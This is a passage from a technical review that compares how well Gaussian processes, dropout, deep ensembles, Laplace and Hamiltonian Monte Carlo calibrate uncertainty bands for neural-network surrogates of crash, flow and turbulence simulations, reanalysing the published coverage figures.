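where $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation at test point $i$. For correct error bars, these values have a variance of 1. A variance of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as predicted, and a variance below 1 means that the bands are too wide. The second measure was the distribution of the predicted uncertainties themselves. If two methods both pass the first test, the one with the smaller uncertainties is better.

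On the ship problem with ten inputs, the Gaussian process was well calibrated and had some of the smallest uncertainties. Ensembles and dropout networks were also well calibrated when they had an extra output layer that learned the noise level. A plain ensemble was overconfident, probably in part because it had no noise term to account for the random waves. The Bayesian network, trained by variational inference, was also overconfident, and it performed so poorly that the later comparison omits it.

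On wave turbulence with four inputs, the Gaussian process again did fairly well, though the study gives the training set for this case as 462 points in one place and 2,000 in another. With 20 inputs, the Gaussian process's uncertainties still matched its errors but were much larger than those of the networks, which were mostly well calibrated. Dropout had the smallest uncertainties but was slightly less well calibrated, because it underestimated its largest errors.

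Guth and colleagues therefore recommend Gaussian processes for problems with low-dimensional structure, and dropout with a rate of 50% for problems that are truly high-dimensional. They chose that rate from tests on the ten-input ship problem, where 25% gave overconfident bands and 75% gave bands that were too wide. They judged the bands on 1,000 validation points. A team with 50 runs can't repeat that tuning and would have to assume that the same rate suits a different simulator.

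In another experiment on the ship data, Guth and colleagues replaced the ten wave coefficients with the full wave record, sampled at 1,024 points in time. This multiplied the number of inputs by about 100 and added more than 250,000 weights, but the wave records still varied in only ten independent ways, so the training data covered the design space as densely as before. An ensemble with a noise layer became much more certain without becoming overconfident, apparently because the network could use the shape of the waves more easily than the coefficients.

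### Worse error bars, or a different ranking?

These results show that the ranking of methods changes with dimension. The Gaussian process went from the best choice to one with far wider bands than the networks. Similarly, in earlier optimisation tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, linearised Laplace and a Gaussian process both worked with two inputs, but only Laplace worked with 784.

Neither study shows that error bars become less reliable as inputs are added. In the MIT study, the training set grew from 25 points to 10,000 as the inputs increased from 2 to 20, so the effects of $d$ and $N$ can't be separated. The Gaussian process also stayed calibrated at 20 inputs, where its bands were appropriately wide because its predictions were poor. A test of dimension alone would have to hold $N$ fixed, at 50 for example, and add inputs to functions of similar complexity. The results with many inputs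 also come from training sets that few surrogate builders could produce. Roberts and colleagues consider neural networks well suited to surrogates when there are many inputs and many simulation runs are possible, and a team with ten inputs and 50 runs meets only the first condition.

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared Gaussian processes with ensembles, dropout and variational inference as surrogates for part of a turbulence model. On cases like those in training, an exact Gaussian process was the most accurate and the ensemble came second. None of the methods generalised to cases outside the training data. This matters when there are many inputs, because a new design is then likely to lie outside the region that the training runs cover, even if each input is within its own range.

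Tests with many inputs can also make a flat uncertainty band look better than it is. For two random points in a unit cube, the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 84% of its mean with two inputs, but only 26% with 20. Random test points are then all at similar distances from the training data, so a band of constant width can match most of the errors after tuning. This may partly explain why dropout did well with 20 inputs even though its bands are flat with one or two. It would also fit the one weakness that Guth and colleagues found, since a nearly constant band is too narrow where the errors are largest.

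## When the true function is known, which methods cover it?

Testing the suspicion that flat bands only look good when there are many inputs requires knowing the true function everywhere. Synthetic tests make this possible by replacing the simulator with a formula. Researchers can then measure errors in the middle of a gap, set the noise to zero, and repeat the experiment on hundreds of training sets using very little computation. They can also draw the test functions from a known prior, so the exact posterior is the right answer by construction. However, a formula may not behave like a crash simulation.

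### Five requirements for a noise-free band

The most thorough test of this kind comes from Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, who studied neural networks trained on few points without noise. They first set out five requirements for epistemic uncertainty:

1. The width of the band is never negative.
2. Without noise, the width is zero at every training point.
3. The band widens with distance from the training points, including in the gaps between them.
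4. That distance depends mostly on the features that matter for the prediction.
5. As training points accumulate, the width shrinks to zero wherever data keep arriving.

They prove that the second requirement holds for the exact posterior under any prior that does not contradict the data. Monte Carlo dropout violates this requirement, even though the Bayesian justification for dropout implies that it should hold. The fourth requirement concerns inputs that have little effect on the output. For example, if the thickness of a steel part barely affects the intrusion, two car designs that differ only in that thickness should count as close. A Gaussian process with one fixed length scale for all inputs can't learn this. The fifth requirement is appropriate only for a network flexible enough to represent the true function.

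NOMU, the method that Heiss and colleagues propose, builds the requirements into training. One network predicts the output and a second, connected to it, predicts a raw uncertainty $r(x)$. The training loss is

$$\sum_{n}\big(\hat f(x_n)-y_n\big)^2 + a\sum_n r(x_n)^2 + b\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, e^{-\kappa r(x)},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The second term pulls the uncertainty towards zero at the training points. The third pushes it up across the whole input space, which takes random inputs but no simulation results. Dropout's loss has no such term. The user also sets the largest uncertainty allowed far from the data, so the width there is an assumption, as it is with the prior in a Gaussian process.

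### Eight points on ten known functions

Heiss and colleagues tested the methods on ten functions of one input, including steps, kinks, polynomials and sine waves, with inputs and outputs scaled to between −1 and 1. For each function they drew eight random noise-free training points, trained every method, measured errors at 100 test points, and repeated this 500 times. The dropout network used a dropout rate of 0.2 and 100 forward passes, and the deep ensemble had five members. Each had about four million weights.

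Dropout's bands did not narrow at the training points and widened only a little away from them. The ensemble's bands sometimes had very different widths at the two ends of the range for no clear reason, and sometimes stayed wide at training points. The bands from NOMU and the Gaussian process closed at the training points and widened between them.

The scores don't match these impressions well. One score is the band's mean width, averaged over all coverage levels from 0 to 100%. Its median over the 5,000 runs was 0.21 for NOMU, 0.22 for the ensemble, 0.30 for dropout and 0.33 for the Gaussian process. The median negative log-likelihood was −1.02 for dropout and about −1.75 for the other three. So the ensemble's odd shapes barely hurt its scores. Dropout even had the best or joint best width score on three of the most rapidly varying functions. Eight points give little information about a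 function that oscillates between them, so a flat band is a reasonable guess.

Both scores measure only the shape of the band. Before computing the likelihood, Heiss and colleagues multiplied each method's standard deviation by whichever constant gave the best result in that run, and the width score ignores overall scale. A band ten times too narrow everywhere would therefore score as well as a correct one. This matters most for ensembles, which typically needed a constant about ten times as large as the other methods did to reach the same coverage. With eight training points, an ensemble's unscaled band is therefore probably far too narrow. Finding the best constant also required the true function, which an engineer doesn't have.

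### Random functions with 1 to 20 inputs

In a second test, Heiss and colleagues used a network with Gaussian weights to generate 200 random functions for each number of inputs, and trained on eight points per input. This time each method used one constant for all 200 functions. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) without its constant term of 0.92. The last column is a control that combines NOMU's predictions with a band of constant width.

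| Inputs | Training points | NOMU | Gaussian process | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Constant band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −1.65 | −1.08 | −0.34 | −0.38 | −0.86 |
| 2 | 16 | −1.16 | −0.52 | −0.33 | −0.77 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.33 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 80 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 160 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

NOMU and the constant band make the same predictions, so the difference between their scores measures how much the shape of the band affects the score. NOMU's shaped band scores better by 0.79 with one input, 0.35 with two and 0.04 with five, but slightly worse with 10 and 20. This supports the suspicion about flat bands, and Heiss and colleagues call the score flawed from ten inputs up because hardly any random test point lies near the training data. When they drew the inputs close to a five-dimensional plane inside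 the ten-dimensional space, as may happen in real designs, NOMU beat the constant band again, by 0.11.

Neither dropout nor the ensemble beat the constant band for any number of inputs. Their predictions differ from NOMU's, so part of the shortfall may come from larger prediction errors rather than from the bands. With the best width, the constant band's score equals one half plus the logarithm of the root-mean-square error, which gives typical errors of about 0.26 with one input and 0.65 with 20. The functions have a standard deviation of about 1, so 160 points still leave about 40% of the variance of a 20-input function unexplained.

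The ensemble tied with NOMU on the ten fixed functions but fell far behind on random functions of one input. One likely reason is that the first test allowed a different rescaling constant for each run, while the second did not. No single constant can correct an ensemble whose raw spread is five times too small on one function and twenty times too small on the next. The first test also reported medians, which hide occasional very bad results, while the second reported averages.

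Heiss and colleagues were testing their own method, NOMU, against rivals. They used settings for NOMU that worked well across these synthetic functions, but took the rivals' settings from the literature. Tuning the dropout rate might have narrowed the gap. The Gaussian process, rather than NOMU, had the best scores on a set of eleven functions with two inputs.

### Using the bands to find an optimum

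Bayesian optimisation uses the bands to choose which point to evaluate next, so reliable bands should mean fewer wasted runs. Heiss and colleagues tested this on five functions each with 5, 10 and 20 inputs. Each search started with eight random points and added 64 more, one at a time, wherever the upper edge of the band was highest. The table gives the average final regret, which is the relative gap between the best value found and the true maximum.

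| Inputs | NOMU | Gaussian process | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.117 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.171 | 0.280 |

Dropout had the lowest average regret with ten inputs, despite its tube-shaped bands. Two features of the set-up may have helped it. Heiss and colleagues scaled each method's initial band to two different widths and reported the better result. They also widened the band whenever the next point would have been very close to one already sampled. Without such a rule, a dropout search can keep sampling the same places, as it did in the ship-propulsion test by Foong and colleagues.

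*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* is a broader comparison by Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), who had no method of their own to promote. They used standard test functions, six applied problems such as placing cellular coverage, and several problems with hundreds or thousands of inputs. No surrogate was consistently best. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally did best among finite networks with uncertain weights. Deep ensembles and linearised Laplace were weaker, and Gaussian processes performed well on the standard functions. On the problems with many inputs, the best surrogate was usually the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network.

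Li and colleagues also examined why ensembles did badly. With fewer training points, the members' predictions could disagree less, even though epistemic uncertainty should increase. The members' weights were also more alike, and the loss changed relatively little along a straight line between two members' weights, so separate training runs were reaching related solutions. Adding members made little difference, but the ensemble improved greatly in a test that started from 2,000 points.

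Li and colleagues' result for Laplace conflicts with that of Kristiadi and colleagues, whose linearised Laplace surrogates matched or beat a Gaussian process. Architecture explains only part of the difference, since Laplace improved only slightly when Li and colleagues switched to the smaller network from the other study. The way the prior was chosen may matter more, though neither study tested this. Kristiadi and colleagues used the marginal likelihood, while Li and colleagues chose among nine combinations of prior and noise variance by the likelihood of a random fifth of the runs, which is two points when a search starts with ten runs.

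Kristiadi and colleagues also ran two tests outside optimisation, with conflicting results. On four standard regression datasets with 1 to 200 training points, a single network with Laplace could get a better likelihood than an ensemble of five. On seven problems from the Neural Testbed, where the true probabilities are known, Laplace was clearly worse. Its two versions scored 0.64 and 0.57, where 0 is perfect and 1 is a uniform guess, compared with 0.39 for a plain network and 0.38 for an ensemble. All four classified about 92% of the test points correctly, so the difference was in the probabilities they assigned.

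### Why a good search doesn't prove good coverage

A search needs the band only to rank candidate designs. If it picks the design with the highest value of $\mu(x) + c\,\sigma(x)$, adding the same amount to $\sigma(x)$ at every input changes the coverage, possibly from 50% to 100%, but not the chosen design. A search can also succeed with bands that are wrong across most of the input space, as long as they don't keep it from finding the optimum.

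In an extreme example, Li and colleagues searched over 200 network designs for the one with which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found the best cellular coverage. The selected design assumed a noise variance of 26.3 for outputs scaled to a variance of 1. Its 95% band for new measurements would have a half-width of at least ten times the outputs' standard deviation. Yet it optimised about as well as the original model, whose noise variance was at most 1.

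Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) studied this question most directly in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*. They ran 1,000 searches with each of four surrogates, on problems with 1 to 10 inputs, and compared regret with calibration error, the mismatch between nominal and actual coverage. When all the surrogates were pooled, worse calibration went with higher regret (correlation 0.28). Within the Gaussian processes, the deep ensembles and the random forests, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.07. Within the networks trained by variational inference it was −0.23, so the better-calibrated ones did slightly worse. The overall correlation arose because some types of surrogate are both better calibrated and better at optimisation.

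Foldager and colleagues then corrected the bands during the search. The ensembles' calibration error fell from 0.024 to 0.017, but their final regret rose from 0.0022 to 0.0038, a small change compared with the variation between runs. By contrast, in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023), Gaussian processes with bands corrected after each step reached lower minima than uncorrected ones, though the averages cover only five runs per function. Better calibration may help some searches, but a successful search is still weak evidence of calibration.

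Researchers nevertheless choose uncertainty methods by how well they guide a search. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues, 2026) compared last-layer Laplace, dropout and a method based on the training path by how many of the best drug candidates each retrieved from libraries of millions of molecules. The researchers adopted Laplace because it was the strongest or most consistent, and left a systematic study of calibration to future work. Each search used 100,000 evaluations, so the result is little evidence of how the methods perform when data is scarce.

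### Is the approximation or the model to blame?

An uncertainty band may miss the true function because of the approximation or because of the Bayesian model being approximated. Better inference fixes this only if the exact posterior would have covered the function. Otherwise, the prior or the noise model is wrong for that simulator.

Random functions drawn from a known prior help separate errors caused by the prior from errors caused by the approximation, because the prior is correct by construction. Heiss and colleagues, who ran this test, prove that its average negative log-likelihood measures the distance from the exact posterior, up to a constant that is the same for every method. No method can therefore beat the exact posterior on average. With one input, dropout scored 1.31 worse than NOMU, so it falls short of the exact posterior by at least about that much. The approximation is the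 likely cause, because the dropout network had the same layers as the networks that generated the functions. The comparison by Foong and colleagues also supports this, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo widened the uncertainty band between two clusters of data and dropout on the same kind of network did not.

Izmailov and colleagues run several chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, computing every gradient on the full training set, to get as close as possible to the exact posterior. They call this the most precise tool available for studying these posteriors. Other versions reduce computation by using a random subset of the data at each step. One such version was much less reliable than the full method in tests by Li and colleagues.

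But even with accurate sampling, the user still has to choose the model. Li and colleagues ran full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on four points from a simple function and varied one setting at a time. Raising the prior variance of the weights from 0.1 to 10 turned a collapsed uncertainty band into one that was wide between the points. Using more layers or wider layers also widened the band. With a noise variance of 10, the network hardly fitted the points. The data were the same each time, so the differences came from the model, and an engineer can't use better inference to decide which band to believe.

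A wrong prior can, on its own, reduce coverage far below the nominal level. Suppose a prior implies that outputs far from the data have a standard deviation of 1, but the simulator's outputs there have a standard deviation of 3. The exact 95% band then has a half-width of 1.96 and covers only about 49% of the true values.

Comparing two surrogates with exact inference shows how much depends on the prior. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary Gaussian process with an infinitely wide network by the log-likelihood each gave to 1,000 random points from the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local optima. The Gaussian process scored 0.36 higher per point with 10 inputs, but the infinitely wide network scored 1.7 higher per point with 100. In another test, they combined one surrogate's predictions with another's uncertainty. On problems with more inputs, the best combination was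 the mean from a network fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the uncertainty from a Gaussian process. This suggests that the network's predictions were better than its uncertainty estimates, though the combinations were again judged by success in optimisation.

Fewer studies measure coverage directly. Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, reports coverage on ten standard functions at a nominal level of 90%. The paper compares neural networks sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with a Bayesian bootstrap. The bootstrap gives the training points random weights, estimates how the fitted network would change, and tunes the size of the changes on held-out data.

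| Function | Inputs | Sampled network | Bayesian bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole | 8 | 75% | 97.5% |
| Ishigami | 3 | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Branin | 2 | 85% | 80% |
| Hartmann | 3 | 80% | 77.5% |
| Friedman 1 | 5 | 90% | 95% |
| Friedman 2 | 4 | 85% | 70% |
| Friedman 3 | 4 | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Forrester | 1 | 87.5% | 90% |
| Currin | 2 | 92.5% | 85% |
| Park | 4 | 90% | 95% |
| Average | | 86% | 86% |

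Gibson describes the sampled networks' bands as systematically too narrow, with coverage around 55%, but the table shows much milder undercoverage. Coverage is below 90% on seven of the ten functions, and its average is the same as the rival method's. The sampled networks also had the better likelihood on seven functions. Every function's coverage is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 test predictions per function and a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so most of the individual shortfalls could be due to chance. Only the 75% coverage on the borehole function, an eight-input model of water flow, is hard to attribute to chance. The sampling took between 2 and 65 seconds per function, so the chains may also have been too short to explore the posterior.

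Other recent results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo include bands that are too narrow and bands that are too wide. Sheinkman and Wade's 2025 bands were too narrow, while in a test by Jiménez and colleagues the same year, the average variance with 100 points was about 50 times the reference. An unfinished chain usually makes a band too narrow, so it is a poor explanation for the wide one. An unsuitable prior or noise level can cause either error. Izmailov and colleagues cite another reason to doubt the models, which is that some networks predict better when researchers artificially sharpen the posterior. If the prior and noise model were right and the sampling accurate, sharpening should make predictions worse on average.

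Both explanations are therefore correct, but they account for different faults. Better inference can fix the flatness of dropout's uncertainty band across a gap in the training data, but it can't fix a width that is wrong because of the prior.

An engineer can test the inference method separately from the prior. They draw a random set of weights from the prior, use that network as the true function, generate 50 runs from it with the assumed noise, and apply the method. Over many such functions, the exact posterior's 95% bands contain the truth 95% of the time, because each function came from the prior. If the method's measured coverage is 80%, the inference is at fault. If coverage is 95% on these functions but 80% on the simulator, the prior or the noise model is at fault. Testing on functions drawn from the prior takes only computing time, but testing on the simulator requires real simulations.

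## Why do comparisons on engineering surrogates disagree?

Researchers usually test a real simulator's surrogate on simulations that the network has not seen, and the results have been contradictory. Two recent crash studies used related networks and the same type of dropout, but bands of about two standard deviations contained the simulated displacement 100% of the time in one study and less than half the time in the other. Most of the contradictions come from differences in what the bands include, whether anyone rescaled them, and which simulations the researchers tested them on.

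### The main results side by side

Chavare compared concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rates, with a deep ensemble of ten networks on the bumper beam from the first section. The dropout network was run 50 times per prediction, and both methods used the same architecture, data and number of training epochs. Tangsali and colleagues applied concrete dropout to a full car body, with 33 part thicknesses and 135 training runs. The two studies are closely connected, since Chavare supplied the crash data for the second and both used NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo software.

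Tangsali and colleagues also trained networks on 3,252 car shapes to predict air pressure and friction on the cars' surfaces. On this task, they compared dropout with an ensemble of five networks and with a network whose output layer is a Gaussian process.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, studied neural operators, networks that map a whole input field to a whole solution field. For one problem, seepage through a material whose permeability jumps from place to place, they trained a network of 1.2 million weights on 1,000 simulations and compared dropout, Laplace and an ensemble with two methods of their own.

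The table gives the coverage and, in brackets, the average size of the band. Sizes are standard deviations in the first three rows and normalised half-widths in the last, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Problem | Training cases | Test cases | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper beam | 85 | 5 | 100% (3.5 mm) | 42% (1.9 mm) | none |
| Car body crash | 135 | 7 | 46% (10.1 mm) | not tested | Gaussian process, 83% (44.7 mm) |
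| Car aerodynamics | 3,252 | 100 | 51% (3.1) | 68% (5.2) | Gaussian process, 90% (9.4) |
| Seepage | 1,000 | 100 | 99.0% (2.34) | 99.8% (1.73) | Laplace, 86.9% (0.77) |

For the bumper beam, the standard deviations are a quarter of the full widths. Chavare gives dropout's mean full width as 13.75 mm, but the five runs in the same table average 14.15 mm, which is the value used here.

Dropout took less computation to train than the ensembles. On the bumper beam, training took 2.6 hours with dropout on a modest graphics processor and about ten hours with the ensemble on a much faster one. On the seepage problem, training one network took about 10 minutes. Dropout's repeated passes or Laplace's curvature calculation added about one minute, while the ensemble took more than 100 minutes to train. But each aerodynamic prediction took 20 evaluations with dropout, five with the ensemble and one with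 the Gaussian process.

### Some bands include leftover error

The Gaussian process had the best coverage on car aerodynamics mainly because its band included an extra term. The network learned the typical size of its leftover errors and added that variance to the epistemic variance. The dropout and ensemble bands reflected only the spread between predictions, although Tangsali and colleagues note that both methods could include a similar term.

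The Gaussian process's epistemic standard deviation was only 9.6% of its total standard deviation. Its typical errors were 1.25 times the total. If the epistemic share were the same everywhere, those errors would be about 13 times the epistemic standard deviation alone. The Gaussian process would then drop from best in the table to worst, behind the ensemble at 3.1 and dropout at 4.3.

The car body crash shows the same effect more directly. Over the whole mesh, the Gaussian process covered 78% of displacements with the leftover-error term and 55% without it, while dropout covered 49%. Most of the Gaussian process's apparent advantage therefore came from that term. It was also much less accurate than dropout at the points where engineers measure intrusion, with a root-mean-square error of 59.5 mm compared with 30.5 mm.

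Methods tend to have more similar coverage when they all include a noise term. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025) estimated the chemical composition of rocks from spectra like those the Curiosity rover records on Mars. Labelled data are scarce because each training rock needs a laboratory analysis, and they trained on 375 rocks. They compared an ensemble, a Laplace approximation and variational inference, and all three bands included a learned noise variance for each of nine oxides. All three methods reached the nominal 95% coverage for most oxides, although Laplace and variational inference fell well below it for potassium oxide. This result reveals little about the epistemic part of the band, since a large noise term can cover most errors by itself.

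### Rescaled bands and raw bands

The ensemble covered 42% of test points on the bumper beam and 68% on car aerodynamics, but 99.8% on the seepage problem. The seepage result doesn't show that an ensemble's own spread is reliable, because Song and colleagues had multiplied each method's band by a constant chosen on held-out data. Tangsali and colleagues found that the standard deviations behind their raw aerodynamic bands had to grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout to match the errors.

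After rescaling, the seepage bands still differed in coverage, so their widths are hard to compare. Dropout's band was three times as wide as Laplace's but covered 12 percentage points more. If the errors are Gaussian, raising Laplace's coverage from 86.9% to dropout's 99.0% would require a band 1.7 times as wide. Laplace's average half-width would then rise from 0.77 to about 1.3, still well below dropout's 2.34, so Laplace would be the better method at equal coverage.

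The assumption may unfairly favor Laplace. Laplace's half-width averaged 0.48 at the points it missed and 0.82 at the points it covered, so it tended to miss where its band was narrow. Covering those points could require a larger multiplier. The researchers could settle the question by rescaling every method to the same coverage on one set of simulations and comparing the widths on another.

On the seepage problem, Song and colleagues' two methods gave bands with average half-widths of 2.73 and 2.03, both wider than the ensemble's 1.73, and had about the same coverage. These results don't support their description of the methods as giving tighter bands than the alternatives. The methods' advantage over the ensemble on this problem was shorter training time.

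### Dropout's width doesn't follow its error

Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty intervals were too wide in some studies and too narrow in others. Their width depends on the dropout rate and the trained weights, so the surrogate's errors may be smaller than that width on an easy problem and much larger on a harder one.

Dropout rates differed greatly between studies. The learned rates ended between 0.08 and 0.14 on the bumper beam, while two turbulence studies used a fixed rate of 0.001. With the same weights, the one-layer variance formula gives an uncertainty band about ten times as wide at a rate of 0.1 as at 0.001.

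Learning the dropout rates doesn't remove this choice, because in both crash studies the user set the strength of the term that keeps the rates away from zero. Chavare started all the rates at 0.10, and they stayed fairly close to that value. Tangsali and colleagues started at 0.05. In their crash model, some rates rose to nearly 0.5 while others stayed small, and the rates were still changing after the point in training that gave the most accurate predictions. They used the network from that point, so its uncertainty band depended partly on when they stopped.

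The crash results also differ because the car body problem is harder than the bumper problem. The 85 bumper runs are equivalent to a grid with about nine settings for each of two thicknesses, while the 135 car body runs are equivalent to 1.2 settings for each of 33 thicknesses. Dropout's relative error over the whole mesh was about five times as large on the car body (22%) as on the bumper (4.5%), but its average standard deviation at the measured points was only about three times as large. This comparison is rough because the two structures deform by different amounts, but it suggests that dropout's errors grew more than its uncertainty band did on the harder problem.

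The turbulence studies show that the same method can be overconfident or underconfident. Flow simulations often use a turbulence closure, a formula that approximates the effect of small eddies. Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained a small network to reproduce a two-input formula of this kind. They compared maps of the error with maps of the predicted standard deviation and found that dropout was underconfident, while an ensemble of 40 networks was overconfident in places. At one point, the ensemble's error was 0.018 and its standard deviation was 0.006.

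In the follow-up by the same group, *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, dropout's uncertainty estimates were again too wide when the training data covered the whole input range. But when the group trained on only one part of the range and tested on all of it, dropout became extremely overconfident. On a calibration measure where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible, it scored 0.49 and 0.44 in two such tests, while the ensemble scored 0.14 and 0.12.

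The follow-up's spread column makes sense only as an average variance, so its square root gives a rough standard deviation to compare with the typical error. With full training data, dropout's standard deviation was about 2.6 times the typical error, but in the two partial tests it was only about 1/13 and 1/49 of the error. The ensemble's standard deviation roughly matched the typical error with full data and was about half of it in the partial tests.

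The very low dropout rate may explain some of this. The network has 60 hidden units, so at a rate of 0.001 no unit is off in about 94% of passes. Grogan and colleagues used 150 passes, so only about nine would differ from the full network. Switching off one of the 20 units in a layer can change the prediction considerably, so those few passes could produce a large standard deviation. At an input where none of the dropped units has much effect on the prediction, the standard deviation could be almost zero.

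Both turbulence studies trained a network with 963 weights on up to 80,000 points, so neither tests how the methods perform with little data. Grogan and colleagues doubt that dropout's uncertainty bands would also be wide in networks with many more weights than data points.

### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

The bumper beam networks shared an error, which an ensemble can't detect. Nine of the ten had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. On two of the five test runs, their predictions also nearly coincided. The full width of the band was 2.4 mm on one run and 3.7 mm on the other, and the true curve lay outside it about 95% of the time. More networks trained in the same way would probably have predicted nearly the same wrong curves.

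The ensemble did better on the other three runs, where it covered 65% to 67%, but this depended on a training failure. One network converged badly and had a test error of 6.7%. If nine networks agree and one differs from them by a distance $D$, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9}\;D = 0.3\,D,$$

and the full band of four standard deviations is $1.2D$ wide. The measured widths of 10 to 11 mm therefore require only one network about 9 mm away from the rest. Chavare kept the failed network deliberately, on the grounds that occasional poor solutions are part of how an ensemble works.

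Hinds and colleagues, by contrast, trained 30 networks, discarded 19 that predicted a constant composition with a very large noise variance, and used the remaining 11 as the ensemble. Keeping a network that has failed to learn the function adds spread unrelated to how well the data determine the answer. Keeping and discarding such networks are both defensible, but the choice affects the bands so much that "a deep ensemble" can describe quite different methods.

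Ensemble members also shared errors on the larger aerodynamic dataset, where the ensemble's typical error was about three times the standard deviation of its members' predictions. The members' average squared error is the ensemble's squared error plus the variance of their predictions, so roughly 90% of it came from the error they shared and 10% from their disagreement.

### Five crashes are not 505 tests

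Chavare's 505 comparisons come from only five crashes, so they are worth far fewer than 505 independent tests. For $S$ simulations with $q$ points each, the equivalent number of independent comparisons is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Sq}{1+(q-1)\,r},$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between being inside the band at one point and at another point in the same simulation. With $r = 0$, all 505 count. With $r = 0.5$, they are worth about ten, and with $r = 1$ only five.

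The ensemble's coverage in the five runs was 5%, 67%, 6%, 67% and 65%, an average of 42%. Because the runs vary so much, the standard error of this average is about 15 percentage points, compared with 2 if the 505 comparisons were independent. The 505 comparisons therefore give about as much information as 11 independent ones. A rough 95% interval for the ensemble's coverage is 1% to 83%, so the ensemble was overconfident, but the 42% figure is very imprecise.

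The same problem affects the other studies. Song and colleagues checked the seepage bands at 7,225 grid points in each of 100 simulations. If the results within each simulation had a correlation of only 0.1, the 722,500 comparisons would give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Hinds and colleagues tested on about 225 spectra from each of 48 rocks, or roughly 10,800 in total, but all the spectra from one rock share the same true composition. A measured coverage of 95% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 48 independent tests, compared with 0.2 points with 10,800.

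Researchers can avoid the problem by resampling whole simulations rather than single points, as Tangsali and colleagues did for their aerodynamic tests. Each resample keeps or drops all of a car's surface points together, so the interval reflects the number of cars. This works with 100 cars, but five crashes are too few for any resampling method.

Correlated errors matter for engineering decisions because they can change the uncertainty of quantities such as drag, which is a sum over the car's surface. When Tangsali and colleagues calculated drag from each ensemble member's complete prediction, the standard deviation was 15 to 22 times as large as when they treated the surface points as independent. For dropout, it was only about 1.1 times as large.

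The ensemble members differ over large areas at once, while dropout's deviations mostly cancel, as if each point had its own random noise. Drawing a separate mask for each mesh point would have this effect. The tests did not show which drag band was better, because neither was consistently wider for cars with larger drag errors.

### Does 100% coverage mean the band is too wide?

A correct band of two standard deviations contains about 95% of Gaussian errors, so it would almost never contain all 505 if the comparisons were independent. With only five independent comparisons, a correct band would contain every error in 79% of such tests, and with 11, the number estimated from the ensemble, in 60%. A correct band could therefore well have produced Chavare's result.

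A band three times too wide would produce the same result, and with so few independent tests, a band that is somewhat too narrow could too.

By a rough calculation, dropout's band isn't grossly too wide. Its average half-width was about 7 mm at the node Chavare tracked, which moved about 180 mm at its peak. The relative error over the whole beam was 4.5%, which would be about 8 mm at that peak. The calculation also suggests that the tracked node was easier to predict than the beam as a whole, so coverage at other nodes could be lower.

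The band's width was a weak guide to which designs were hard to predict. It ranged only from 12.6 to 15.3 mm across the five runs. Chavare points out that the least accurate run had the widest band, but this would happen by chance one time in five. The rank correlation between width and error across the runs was 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the ensemble it was 0.7, although the failed network contributed to both the ensemble's width and its average error.

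The most useful additional data would be the errors at the node in millimetres, divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the root-mean-square of this ratio were 0.3 instead of 1, for example, the band would be about three times too wide. Another option is to rescale both bands until each covers 95% and then compare their widths. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate (2.9% error against 4.5%), so its rescaled band could be narrower than dropout's. But the ensemble's coverage ranged from 5% to 67% between runs, so its band could also need a very large multiplier.

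Simulating more test designs would help most. One bumper simulation takes about 15 minutes on a desktop workstation, so 100 new designs would take about 25 hours. With 100 test curves, a correct uncertainty band would rarely reach 100% coverage.

### Inside and outside the training range

Every method usually does better when the test designs resemble the training designs. In the study by Song and colleagues, dropout's coverage after rescaling fell from 99.0% on seepage to 77.6% on airflow around cars with unfamiliar shapes. The tests also differ in that the airflow has several outputs, and a point counted as covered only if all of them were inside their bands. One of the study's own methods, which applies dropout only to the features that the first layer produces, covered 95.1% on the same cars with a band about 7% narrower.

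Tangsali and colleagues trained on cars with sloping rear ends and tested on two other body styles. On the less familiar style, which resembles an estate car, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% larger but its standard deviation was only 11% larger. The error grew by 18% and the standard deviation by 3% for dropout, and by 24% and 4% for the Gaussian process. They also trained dropout and Gaussian process models on 645 simulations of flow around aircraft wings and tested them at angles outside the training range, where uncertainty again grew less than error.

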